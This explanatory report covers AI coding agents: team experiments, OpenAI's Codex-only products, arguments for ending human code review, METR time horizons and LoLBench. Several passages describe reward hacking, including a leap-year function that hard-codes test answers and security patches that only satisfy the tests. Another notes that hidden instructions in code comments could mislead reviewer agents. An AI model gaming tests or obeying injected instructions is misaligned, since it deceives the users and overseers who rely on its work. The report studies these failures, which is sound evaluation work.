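| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change anyone's code. The manager wrote the safety document, a specification, before dividing up the work. The document hardly affected how often agents tested the program, so the researchers infer that it made them write their own parts more cautiously. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible didn't reliably help either.

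The percentages in the last column are less certain than the gains. The model that read the transcripts had access to the number of cases each program had missed, which could have influenced what it recorded. In the recommender job, testing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. The remedies worked more consistently. The lead and document together brought recommender teams close to the single agent's performance with every model except Opus 4.6, and a similar pair of measures worked best for teams of Opus 4.1 agents writing consulting proposals.

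Cursor's root planner is responsible for the whole project, as the manager in the basic team was, but that responsibility wasn't enough in the basic team. The safety lead could also change any part of the program, whereas the root planner writes no code and has to create a task for every repair.

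## OpenAI products with no handwritten code: what people still did

A commercial product has no public standard like the ones that guided the compiler and the browser, so somebody has to decide what customers need, when a version is ready and what to change after it fails. Two teams at OpenAI left all the coding to Codex but made most of these decisions themselves.

### The two products

In OpenAI's *Harness engineering: leveraging Codex in an agent-first world* (2026), engineer Ryan Lopopolo describes an internal product his team built. The first commit dates from late August 2025. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines of code, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. The team grew from three engineers to seven. Hundreds of OpenAI employees have used the product, and some outside testers have an early version. In the Latent Space interview *Extreme Harness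 Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo describes the product as a desktop app with a supporting server.

The rule against handwritten code covered the app, tests, documentation, internal tools, monitoring dashboards and continuous integration settings. Codex also wrote the first version of its own instruction file. A few existing templates guided the initial setup. People wrote prompts and made many design decisions, so Codex did not design the product on its own.

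Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken to code by hand, but the team had no comparison project. For the first six weeks, he was about ten times slower than if he had written the code himself. The million lines of code don't confirm his estimate either, because Codex sometimes rewrote parts of public libraries that a human team would have installed.

The team averaged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. At that rate, 1,500 pull requests would take one engineer about 430 working days, or four engineers about five months, which fits a team that grew from three to seven. Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), notes on a later interview, reports a rise from 3.5 to 70 pull requests per engineer per week. The 3.5 must be a daily rate, since seven engineers merging 3.5 a week each would have needed more than a year to reach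 1,500. If the 70 is correct, the weekly rate rose about fourfold, from 17.5, rather than twentyfold.

The other product is the advertising system in ChatGPT, which OpenAI began testing in February 2026. Brian Yang, one of its engineers, spoke about it in November at QCon San Francisco (2026), a conference for software developers. His abstract puts its annualised revenue at more than $100 million "in under six weeks". That period seems to refer to revenue growth, because the abstract doesn't separately say how long the system took to build. It also doesn't give the team size, amount of code or number of pull requests. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reports that the product contained no human-written code.

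By late August, annualised revenue had passed $1 billion, according to Li Jia (2026), of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The software therefore worked well enough to serve paying advertisers on a large scale. But advertisers would have paid to reach ChatGPT's users, about a billion a week, regardless of who wrote the code.

### What people did instead of coding

When Codex failed at a task, Lopopolo's team looked for a missing tool, document or rule and had Codex add it, rather than correcting the code by hand or telling Codex to try harder.

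In one of his examples, an alert shows that a network request has no timeout (a limit on how long the program waits for a reply). The engineer tells Codex to add one and to change the reliability guide to require one for every network request. Later agents read the guide before they write code, and reviewer agents can check for the same mistake.

The main human jobs were:

| Job | How people did it |
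|---|---|
| Setting priorities | Engineers chose what to build and divided large goals into pieces Codex could manage |
| Interpreting feedback | They turned users' comments into acceptance criteria, the conditions that finished work must meet |
| Supplying tools and documents | They identified what Codex lacked and had it build or write the missing part |
| Setting the architecture | They decided which parts of the program could depend on which others |
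| Reviewing changes | Lopopolo's team read code mostly after the merge, and Yang's reviewed pull requests in batches |
| Approving releases | On the internal product, a person prepared each release and approved a short test of the app |

Yang's abstract similarly assigns intent, architecture, constraints and release decisions to people.

Writing down what the engineers knew took some trial and error. Lopopolo's team first put everything in one large instruction file, which took up room in the context window, went out of date and made it hard to tell which rules mattered. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents. They also had to add decisions made in chat to the repository, because Codex couldn't see them anywhere else.

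Lopopolo used to spend 50% to 70% of his time producing code. He told Tessl's interviewer that his time now divides roughly equally between difficult restructuring and new product ideas, conversations with customers, and scheduling and staffing. In the Latent Space interview, he said that models still need people to lead work that is both hard and new.

### Tests and sandboxes

By February 2026, Codex could take a bug in the internal product from report to merge after a single prompt:

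1. Codex starts a separate copy of the app, with its own logs and performance measurements. It reproduces the bug and records a video of the failure.
2. It writes a fix. Automatic checks then look for violations of the architecture. For example, code that stores data may not depend on code that draws the screen. The error messages explain how to repair each violation.
3. Codex operates the app again, compares the screen before and after the change, and records a second video.
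4. It opens a pull request. The test suite runs, and reviewer agents comment on the code.
5. Codex answers the comments, repairs any build failures and merges the change. It asks a person only if the decision requires judgement.

Before a release, a person still has to approve a smoke test, a quick check that the app's main functions work.

The separate copies keep one agent's experiments from disturbing another's, and the harness deletes each copy's logs and measurements when the task ends. Yang's team also used layered tests and sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what an agent's programs can access outside them. InfoQ lists unsafe agent actions and "slop", or poor or repetitive generated code, among the failures Yang described. He advised other teams to adopt agents gradually.

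These two failures need different remedies. If an agent in a sandbox deletes a database, it may destroy only a test copy. But a sandbox doesn't prevent slop, and most tests don't detect it, since a program with the same function written five times can still give the right answers.

Tests help more when the goal is measurable. Yang's main example was making a slow request faster without causing errors. The agents measure the starting speed, look for the cause of the delay, try a change, and run speed and correctness tests until the improvement holds. Lopopolo's team set similar targets, such as a startup time under 800 milliseconds.

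### Why review became the bottleneck

A million lines in 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines per pull request. A person who reads 500 lines an hour, the speed assumed earlier for Cursor's editor, would need 4.7 hours to read one engineer's 3.5 daily pull requests. At 70 pull requests a week, the reading would take almost 19 hours per working day. Both reading times are probably too low, because pull requests also change and delete older lines.

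Lopopolo's team therefore made human review optional and moved nearly all review to agents. OpenAI's *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor* reports that Codex was also reviewing every internal pull request at the company by December 2025. Lopopolo reads a sample of the merged code to find out where the agents are struggling, and compares his position to leading an organisation of 500 people.

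Codex tried to satisfy every comment from the reviewer agents, so some changes kept growing and their reviews didn't end. The team then allowed Codex to postpone or reject comments, and told the reviewers to favour merging and leave out minor issues. Rajasekaran, by contrast, had to make his evaluator stricter because it approved work with serious faults. A reviewer that favours merging will presumably let more faults through, but Lopopolo doesn't say how many.

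His team also had few checks that could block a merge, and often reran tests that failed intermittently. His reason is that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". That reasoning is plausible for a desktop app, since a person approves each release and merged faults don't reach users immediately. The policy would be riskier for a payment system that goes live after every merge.

Later the team built Symphony, a program that assigns tasks to many Codex agents and keeps them running. When one of its pull requests reaches an engineer, the engineer is meant to decide quickly whether to accept it. If the engineer rejects it, Symphony deletes the work and an agent starts again from scratch. Before the restart, the engineer tries to work out what the first agent lacked.

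### The argument for ending human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus argues that most software teams should stop requiring human review. He reasons as follows:

1. Teams review code to find defects, enforce standards, share knowledge and keep everyone aware of changes.
2. Agents can do each of these things at lower cost and on every change.
3. People can't reliably check agents' code. It looks plausible even when it is wrong, so they approve it because the tests pass and a thorough reading would take too long.
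4. Agents write code faster than people can read it, so the queue for review grows and reviewers hurry.
5. Review is expensive. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on it, and a change often waits more than a day for comments. As agents find more defects, fewer are left for people to find.

He concludes that an independent agent should review each change. People would step in when the agent is uncertain or the risk is high.

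OpenAI's experience supports his point about the queue, but the limits of human reviewers don't prove that agents are good enough to replace them. That depends mainly on how many defects agents find, and much of the evidence he cites on this is in studies from 2022 and 2023, which predate current coding agents.

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a compromise in which an agent first checks each change for simple errors and policy violations, and a person then reviews it rigorously. This would save reviewers some work, but every change would still have to wait for a human review.

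### How many bugs automated reviewers catch

Several benchmarks from 2026 test reviewer agents on pull requests with known problems. In March, *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found that automated reviewers identified about 40% of the issues human reviewers had raised. In November, the best systems in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) caught about a third of known defects.

An agent's review comments can be mostly useful even when it misses most defects. In *CR-Bench-v2*, 78% of the comments by Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but it caught only 8.1% of the known defects. The setup may partly explain the low detection rate, because two of the three agents tested couldn't run code or use other tools. An earlier version, *CR-Bench* (2026), found that none of the four agents it tested caught any memory faults, which usually appear only when a program runs.

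The strongest results come from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which tested AI code review on 1,800 tasks from 100 codebases. Every task contained a bug that people had confirmed and fixed. An agent using Claude Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs people had found before the code was merged and 64.2% of those they found only afterwards. A bug counted as caught only if it appeared in the agent's top five comments.

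The 64.2% is good evidence for Monperrus, since these bugs had escaped whatever checks people made before merging. But the agent also missed about a fifth of the bugs that people had caught in time. Suppose people catch a share $h$ of all the bugs before the merge. The agent alone then catches

$$0.796h + 0.642(1-h)$$

and people and the agent together catch $h + 0.642(1-h)$. For different values of $h$, this gives:

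| People alone | Agent alone | People and agent |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 69% | 75% |
| 50% | 72% | 82% |
| 70% | 75% | 89% |
| 90% | 78% | 96% |

The agent does better than human reviewers unless they catch more than about 76% of the bugs. Keeping human reviewers alongside the agent adds 6 to 18 percentage points. The calculation leaves out bugs that nobody found, and it assumes that people read just as carefully when an agent has already reviewed the code. It also credits human review with every bug found before the merge, although the code's author or a test may have found some of them.

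A second reviewer agent might replace what people contributed. Monperrus suggests using several agents, possibly with different models, and merging only if all of them approve. If two agents each miss 36% of bugs independently, both miss only 13%, but if they miss the same bugs, the second finds nothing new. The same concern applies when one model family both writes and reviews the code. Monperrus would use specialised reviewers for security, but that wouldn't help catch other kinds of bugs.

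Agents did worse on large pull requests that mixed different kinds of change, so smaller pull requests should help. Some agents also trusted misleading descriptions of a change. An attacker could exploit this by hiding instructions to the reviewer in a code comment, and Monperrus acknowledges that no complete defence exists.

### Accountability and understanding

Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible. For other changes, he relies partly on agents to flag uncertainty. But he concedes that a model may silently approve a change it has misjudged. A fixed rule, such as human approval for every change to payment or login code, wouldn't depend on the agent detecting its own mistake.

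An agent might write code that works correctly but still does harm, for example by collecting more data than users would reasonably expect. Monperrus thinks teams should address such problems when they set the requirements and when they monitor the released product. Monitoring would reveal the excess collection only after it had happened, so teams would have to address it in the requirements to prevent it.

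He also cites research at Microsoft that found code review more useful for sharing knowledge and keeping code maintainable than for finding deep bugs. This supports his low opinion of people as bug finders, but it also means that a team without human review loses the main benefit of review. He recommends working in pairs, mentoring and explanations written by agents as substitutes, though the explanations help only if somebody reads them.

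Lopopolo told Tessl's interviewer that a teammate had replaced the codebase's connection to outside tools with a new background program while Lopopolo was using it. Nothing interrupted his work and nobody told him about the change, and he found the discovery "shocking". The team deserves credit for the smooth replacement, but Lopopolo, who had started the project, no longer knew how an important part of it worked.

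### Code that agents keep extending

Codex copies patterns it finds in the repository, including bad ones. Lopopolo's team of four engineers at first spent every Friday removing low-quality code, but this wasn't enough as the codebase grew.

The team then wrote its preferences into the repository as "golden principles", such as using shared functions instead of rewriting the same helper, and checking the form of incoming data instead of guessing it. Background agents regularly search for violations, grade each part of the code and propose repairs. A person can review most of these repairs in under a minute. According to Tessl, the reviewer's approval or rejection also guides the next search.

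Frequent clean-up makes sense if bad patterns spread by copying. If the patterns increased by 10% a week, there would be 12 times as many after six months ($1.1^{26}$). Removing about 9% of them each week would keep the number steady. These rates are illustrative, and Lopopolo reports no measurements of code quality before and after the clean-ups.

In their ChainSWE experiment, Zou and colleagues counted the inconsistencies left in the code after an agent had worked through each of 37 series of bugs. Ordinary Claude Code left 60, or 1.6 per series. With StateHarness, which searches for other code that a change may affect, the agent left 43 but broke more working tests. LongHorizon-Harness, the system with a manager and an auditor, left 69, so more supervision by agents didn't make the code more consistent.

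Each of those series took a single run, whereas a commercial product is extended over months. Zou and colleagues also cite Orlanski and colleagues (2026), who found that the structure of code degrades when agents extend it repeatedly. Cuadron and Gupta's agents failed more often when they started from broken code, which suggests how such damage could slow later work. But badly organised code can still pass its tests, and their experiment doesn't measure the effect of poor organisation.

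Lopopolo writes that his team doesn't know how well the architecture will hold up over years. Pull requests per engineer rose from 3.5 a day in December to between 5 and 10 in January, so the growing codebase hadn't visibly slowed the agents. But the team had switched to GPT-5.2 in between, and a better model could have hidden a decline in code quality. Giving the same model similar tasks on an early and a late version of the repository would separate the effect of the codebase from that of the model.

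## Measuring how long a task agents can finish

The cases so far are hard to compare because each used a different task, model and harness. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives many models the same tasks and measures each task's length by how long a skilled person needs to finish it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to finish tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

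### Timing people, running agents and fitting a curve

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the longer ones in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* is to speed up a Python program by moving its calculations to a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about 8 hours. METR goes through three steps:

1. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take 1, 2 and 4 hours, that is $\sqrt[3]{1 \times 2 \times 4} = 2$ hours.
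2. An agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. Staff then check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success to near-certain failure, to the results.

With $t$ as the human time for a task, the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

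When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The number $k$ sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve depends on the logarithm of time, so lengthening a task from 10 to 20 minutes lowers the odds of success by the same factor as lengthening it from 10 to 20 hours.

METR originally put GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, figures that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes from its report. For 80% success, $(t/h)^k$ has to be one quarter, which gives $k = \ln 4 / \ln(137/25)$, or about 0.81. The same curve then gives the chance of success at any length:

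| Human time for the task | GPT-5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

The 80% horizon is less than a fifth of the 50% horizon. Some gap would exist even if all tasks were equally hard for their length. If every step carries the same risk of failure, as in the first section's arithmetic, the 80% horizon is $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5$, or 32%, of the 50% horizon. For GPT-5 that would be 44 minutes, well above the 25 minutes that METR found.

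The rest of the gap comes from differences between tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the remainder, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model can presumably also fail every time on some tasks much shorter than its horizon, which lowers its success rate on short tasks. Running the agent again helps only on tasks where its results are mixed.

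### From a few minutes to a working week

These are METR's estimates for some of the leading models. All but the last come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks. Dates are release dates, except Claude Mythos Preview's, which is the date of METR's test.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
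| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Before its release, Ajeya Cotra of METR had forecast a leading horizon of about 24 hours for the end of the year, with 40 hours as her 80th percentile. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she concedes that her forecast was too low. By November, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week (roughly 40 hours), according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites an article in The Information.

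In METR's original trend, the leading horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Measured from 2023 with the larger task set, the doubling time was 131 days, a little over four months. The Information's figure for November 2026 is 3.6 months. This fits the reported horizon, since at that rate 5.3 hours becomes 40 hours in about ten and a half months.

A model's horizon depends heavily on the tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes between the two versions of METR's suite. The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes, compared with an hour in the table. The change of tasks also shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, so part of the apparent speed-up came from METR's choice of tasks.

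The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data and finds that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. METR's averages leave out people who failed a task, who would presumably have needed longer. Accounting for their attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that stretches all the horizons equally doesn't change how fast they grow. This wouldn't hold if METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

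Increasing the time horizon by the same factor also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 were almost equally hard for AI, so a model can go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Progress from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in this easier range, so some of the growth between 2023 and early 2025 looks more impressive than it was. Above 30 minutes, METR's assumption that equal factors mean equal progress holds fairly well, so the objection doesn't apply to the growth since early 2025.

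### Why the suite ran out of long tasks

To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people 8 hours or less. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that were estimated to take people more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. With so few failures, the upper end of the curve depends on a handful of tasks, and one more success or failure can move it by hours.

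Adding long tasks takes a lot of skilled work. Timing three people on a 40-hour task takes 120 hours and produces one point on the curve, or none if all three give up. METR also has to make sure that the instructions are clear and that an agent can't easily cheat the scoring program.

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take people 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31. This narrowed the estimate for Opus 4.5, lowering its upper bound from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central figure. But people had completed only 5 of the 31 long tasks under timed conditions, so the other 26 lengths were estimates. When METR added Mythos Preview to its page in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The model's interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, or about one to seven working days.

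METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added much longer tasks. Most of the human completion times in the new suite are expert estimates, so the working-week task length credited to GPT-6 Astra depends more on such estimates than the earlier figures did.

The update also added open-ended tasks that a program can't score. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But according to Faisal, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas every model a year earlier was clearly below it. METR has too few tasks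 of this kind to fit a trend.

For some new models, METR relies on other evidence. In its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) calls the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR bases this judgment mainly on one task, a version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic.

### What the tasks leave out

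METR describes its tasks as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. Much paid work starts with a vaguer request. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment, agents did much worse when requirements arrived gradually, so a horizon measured with complete instructions probably overstates what the same agent can do for a user who hasn't worked out what they want.

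The people METR times are also new to each task. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers who know little about the project. Suppose a newcomer needs two hours to fix a bug in a large codebase, most of it spent learning how the code works, while a maintainer needs 20 minutes. An agent that fixes the bug completes a two-hour task on METR's scale but saves the maintainer 20 minutes.

The tasks also don't involve working with other people, such as asking another team for permission, noticing that two managers want different things, or persuading a customer to accept a later date.

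A failed run does little harm in a test environment, but on a payment system even an 80% success rate could be far too low. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% gives a horizon of about half a minute. This gives a rough idea of how much shorter the horizon becomes when failures do serious harm, but it depends too much on the shape of the curve to count as a measurement.

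METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that success rates fell substantially when it judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in METR's original analysis had a success rate above 30% on the messier half of the tasks. Those models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the figure is weak evidence about current models.

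More recent evidence also shows a gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that 80% horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are 33 and 41 times shorter than METR's chart would suggest. His comparison uses horizons extrapolated from the models' scores on other benchmarks, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but a gap that large would be hard to explain by extrapolation error alone.

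### A week of running time is not a one-week horizon

A time horizon is measured in human working time, not the agent's running time. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent with a 40-hour horizon might finish a week's work in a day.

An agent can also run for a long time without doing long tasks. The agents that wrote Cursor's browser ran for about a week, and those that built the shooter game *Fusepoint* ran for several days. Neither run shows a horizon of a week, because METR bases horizons on how long tasks take people, and an agent would have to succeed at about half of many week-long tasks. One published success doesn't give a success rate, since developers may not report their failures.

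Large jobs can also consist of many short ones. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could work on them at once. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair uncovers a problem that only someone who knows what came before can understand. Cursor's three-week move of its editor from one interface library to another probably involved both kinds of work. Agents could convert many screens separately, but some changes must have affected the whole program.

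With good enough tests, however, a team of agents can finish a project far longer than any one agent's horizon. Cotra observes that agents wrote a C compiler and a browser, jobs that would take a person weeks or months, when their horizons were only hours. The compiler took almost 2,000 sessions, each of which could be short because the tests showed the next agent what was still wrong.

### Larger changes: SWE-bench and LoLBench

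SWE-bench Verified, the version of SWE-bench with checked tasks, is now too easy to distinguish the best models, which score above 80%. Its tasks are also small, and the human solutions change only 38 lines on average, according to *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). SWE-bench Pro, its harder successor, has 731 tasks in several programming languages, and the solutions change 300 lines on average. Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines several software benchmarks. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Claude Fable 5.1 led Astra on this index by 167 points to 164.

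The human solutions to LoLBench's tasks change about 5,500 lines on average. Peng, Wu and colleagues took the tasks from enhancement proposals, in which the developers of a large open-source project describe a planned change and the reasons for it. One proposal was to replace Python's parser, which works out the structure of a program's text. The document explained the new design, but the developers still had to find every part of Python that the change would affect.

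The benchmark has 100 tasks from 29 projects, including Python, Java's OpenJDK and Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers. Each project has at least 50,000 lines of code, and the average is 2.4 million. To qualify, a proposal had to be written before the work and lead to exactly one merged pull request, which had to change at least 1,000 lines in at least 10 files. The average proposal is about 5,000 words long but mentions only 7% of the classes (named units of code) that the developers changed.

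An agent receives the proposal and the code as it was before the change. It has one attempt, up to six hours and no internet access. Two groups of tests then check its work. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass on the developers' solution, so they check whether the new feature works. Tests in the second group pass on both, so they check whether the agent broke existing features.

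The researchers also strengthened the tests for the new features. They made deliberately wrong solutions, for example by removing a function or changing a required value, and added tests that caught them. The tests call only the software's public functions, so an agent may organise its code differently from how the developers did.

Peng, Wu and colleagues combined six models with five harnesses and could run 28 of the 30 pairs. Claude Opus 5 did best, solving 14 of the 100 tasks with each of two harnesses, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent. Half of the 28 agents solved 2% or less. In Claude Code, Opus 5 passed 53% of the tests for new features but completed only 26% of the sections the proposals asked for. It also failed more than a quarter of the tests for existing functions, perhaps partly because some of its changes stopped a whole program from building.

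More time and money didn't improve the result. With mini-SWE-agent, Opus 5 took about three times as long as with Claude Code and cost $43.60 per task instead of $15.30, for the same 14 solutions. In Claude Code, it stopped after 58 minutes on average, although the limit was six hours.

Peng, Wu and colleagues attribute about a third of the failures to incomplete knowledge of the codebase, the most common cause, and a little over a quarter to faulty edits. An agent typically changed some of the right files and missed others. Agents changed between 37% and 65% of the existing files that the developers had changed, depending on the model and harness. They had often looked in the right area, since most of their early actions went into searching the code, but a change to one module may require a matching change in another that the proposal doesn't name.

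They then gave three agents a list of the files in the developers' solution and a description of its functions:

| Agent | Tasks solved from the proposal alone | With files and functions listed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 14% | 34% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% | 25% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1% | 17% |

The researchers conclude that agents have trouble turning a general design into a detailed plan. That is probably the main reason the list helped, but it may also have helped by giving agents the exact names that the tests call. The remaining two thirds of failures show more clearly that, even with a plan taken from a working solution, the best agent usually couldn't carry out the whole change without a mistake.

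The 14% result is for models from the summer of 2026 at their second-highest reasoning setting, and newer models may do better. The agents worked without a separate tester or anyone to answer questions. Nobody timed people on these tasks, so the result can't be converted into a time horizon. But it does suggest that an agent with a time horizon of a working week on METR's tasks will have a shorter one on a codebase of millions of lines.

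The added list of files and functions follows the format of NL2Repo-Bench, a 2025 benchmark in which agents build a whole repository from a written description. These tasks can require as much new code as a LoLBench proposal, but there is no existing software for the code to fit into or break. The compiler and the browser were also built from scratch.

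## When passing the tests is not doing the job

SWE-bench, LoLBench and most of METR's tasks count an agent's work as finished when it passes a set of tests. Code that passes can still contain a fault that the tests don't cover. The project's developers might also refuse to merge code that works correctly, or the agent might use a trick to pass the tests.

A function that recognises leap years can go wrong in all of these ways. A year is a leap year if it divides by 4, except that century years count only if they divide by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 wasn't. Suppose the project tests the function on 2000, 2023 and 2024:

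| What the agent writes | Tests passed | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is yes if the year divides by 4 | 3 of 3 | Wrong for 1900 and 2100 |
| The full rule, in 40 new lines, although the project already has a function for it | 3 of 3 | Right for every year, but the developers now have to maintain two functions |
| The answer is yes for 2000 and 2024 and no for everything else | 3 of 3 | Wrong for 2028 and nearly every other leap year |

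The version with a list of two years is reward hacking. Adding tests helps less against this than against an ordinary mistake. If the project adds a test for 2100, the divide-by-4 version fails, and the agent will probably add the century rule. The list version already passes the 2100 test, and if a test for 2028 exposes it, the agent can add 2028 to the list.

### Faults that the tests miss

A program that treats 1900 as a leap year has a logic bug, meaning it breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. It doesn't crash or print an error. Automated tools rarely detect such bugs, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), because the bugs seldom cause the failures the tools look for. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best.

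An agent can also make a test pass without fixing the underlying fault. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on repairing six serious security flaws in real software. A repair counted as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing what the program did. Both models had a low success rate. They often closed only some of the routes, or added a check that satisfied the tests but left the fault in place. The researchers, who work for the security company 1Password, conclude that highly automated repair currently tends to do more harm than good. Six deliberately complex flaws are a narrow basis for such a general claim, but the results do show that software can pass its tests and still contain the flaw.

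Tests catch more faults if they check general properties as well as single answers. For example, any 400 consecutive years contain exactly 97 leap years, because 100 of them are divisible by 4 but 3 of those are century years that don't count. The divide-by-4 function finds 100 leap years and the list finds at most 2, so checking this property shows that both are wrong. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that infers such properties from existing code and tests them on many inputs. The agent found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, three of the most widely used Python libraries. An inferred property can be wrong, and the researchers checked the bugs extensively by hand before reporting them.

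### Working code that maintainers would reject

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures how often a project's maintainers would accept code that passes its tests. METR recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The pull requests came from five models and covered 95 tasks, and METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written the code.

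Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR counts that rate as a score of 100%, so a model whose code they accepted on 34% of tasks would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models' average score was 24 percentage points lower when the maintainers judged the code than when the tests did, and the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the passing solutions. Without the adjustment, METR's figures imply that the maintainers accepted about 38% of the passing AI solutions, compared with 68% of the human ones.

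The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some solutions didn't fix the reported problem, and others fixed it but broke something else. The tests missed both kinds of fault. The rest were rejected for code quality, such as being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. The reasons for rejection changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing solutions failed to fix the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many more solutions fell short only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved that quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than Anthropic's models'.

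In case the maintainers were too strict, METR also counted every solution that the maintainers rated at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human solutions met. By that standard, the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests.

The agents benefited because the maintainers overlooked missing tests, which they would normally ask for. But each agent was at a disadvantage in having only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their code after comments. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human solutions, which could have hurt the agents in the comparison. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, which OpenAI's "golden principles" are also meant to fix.

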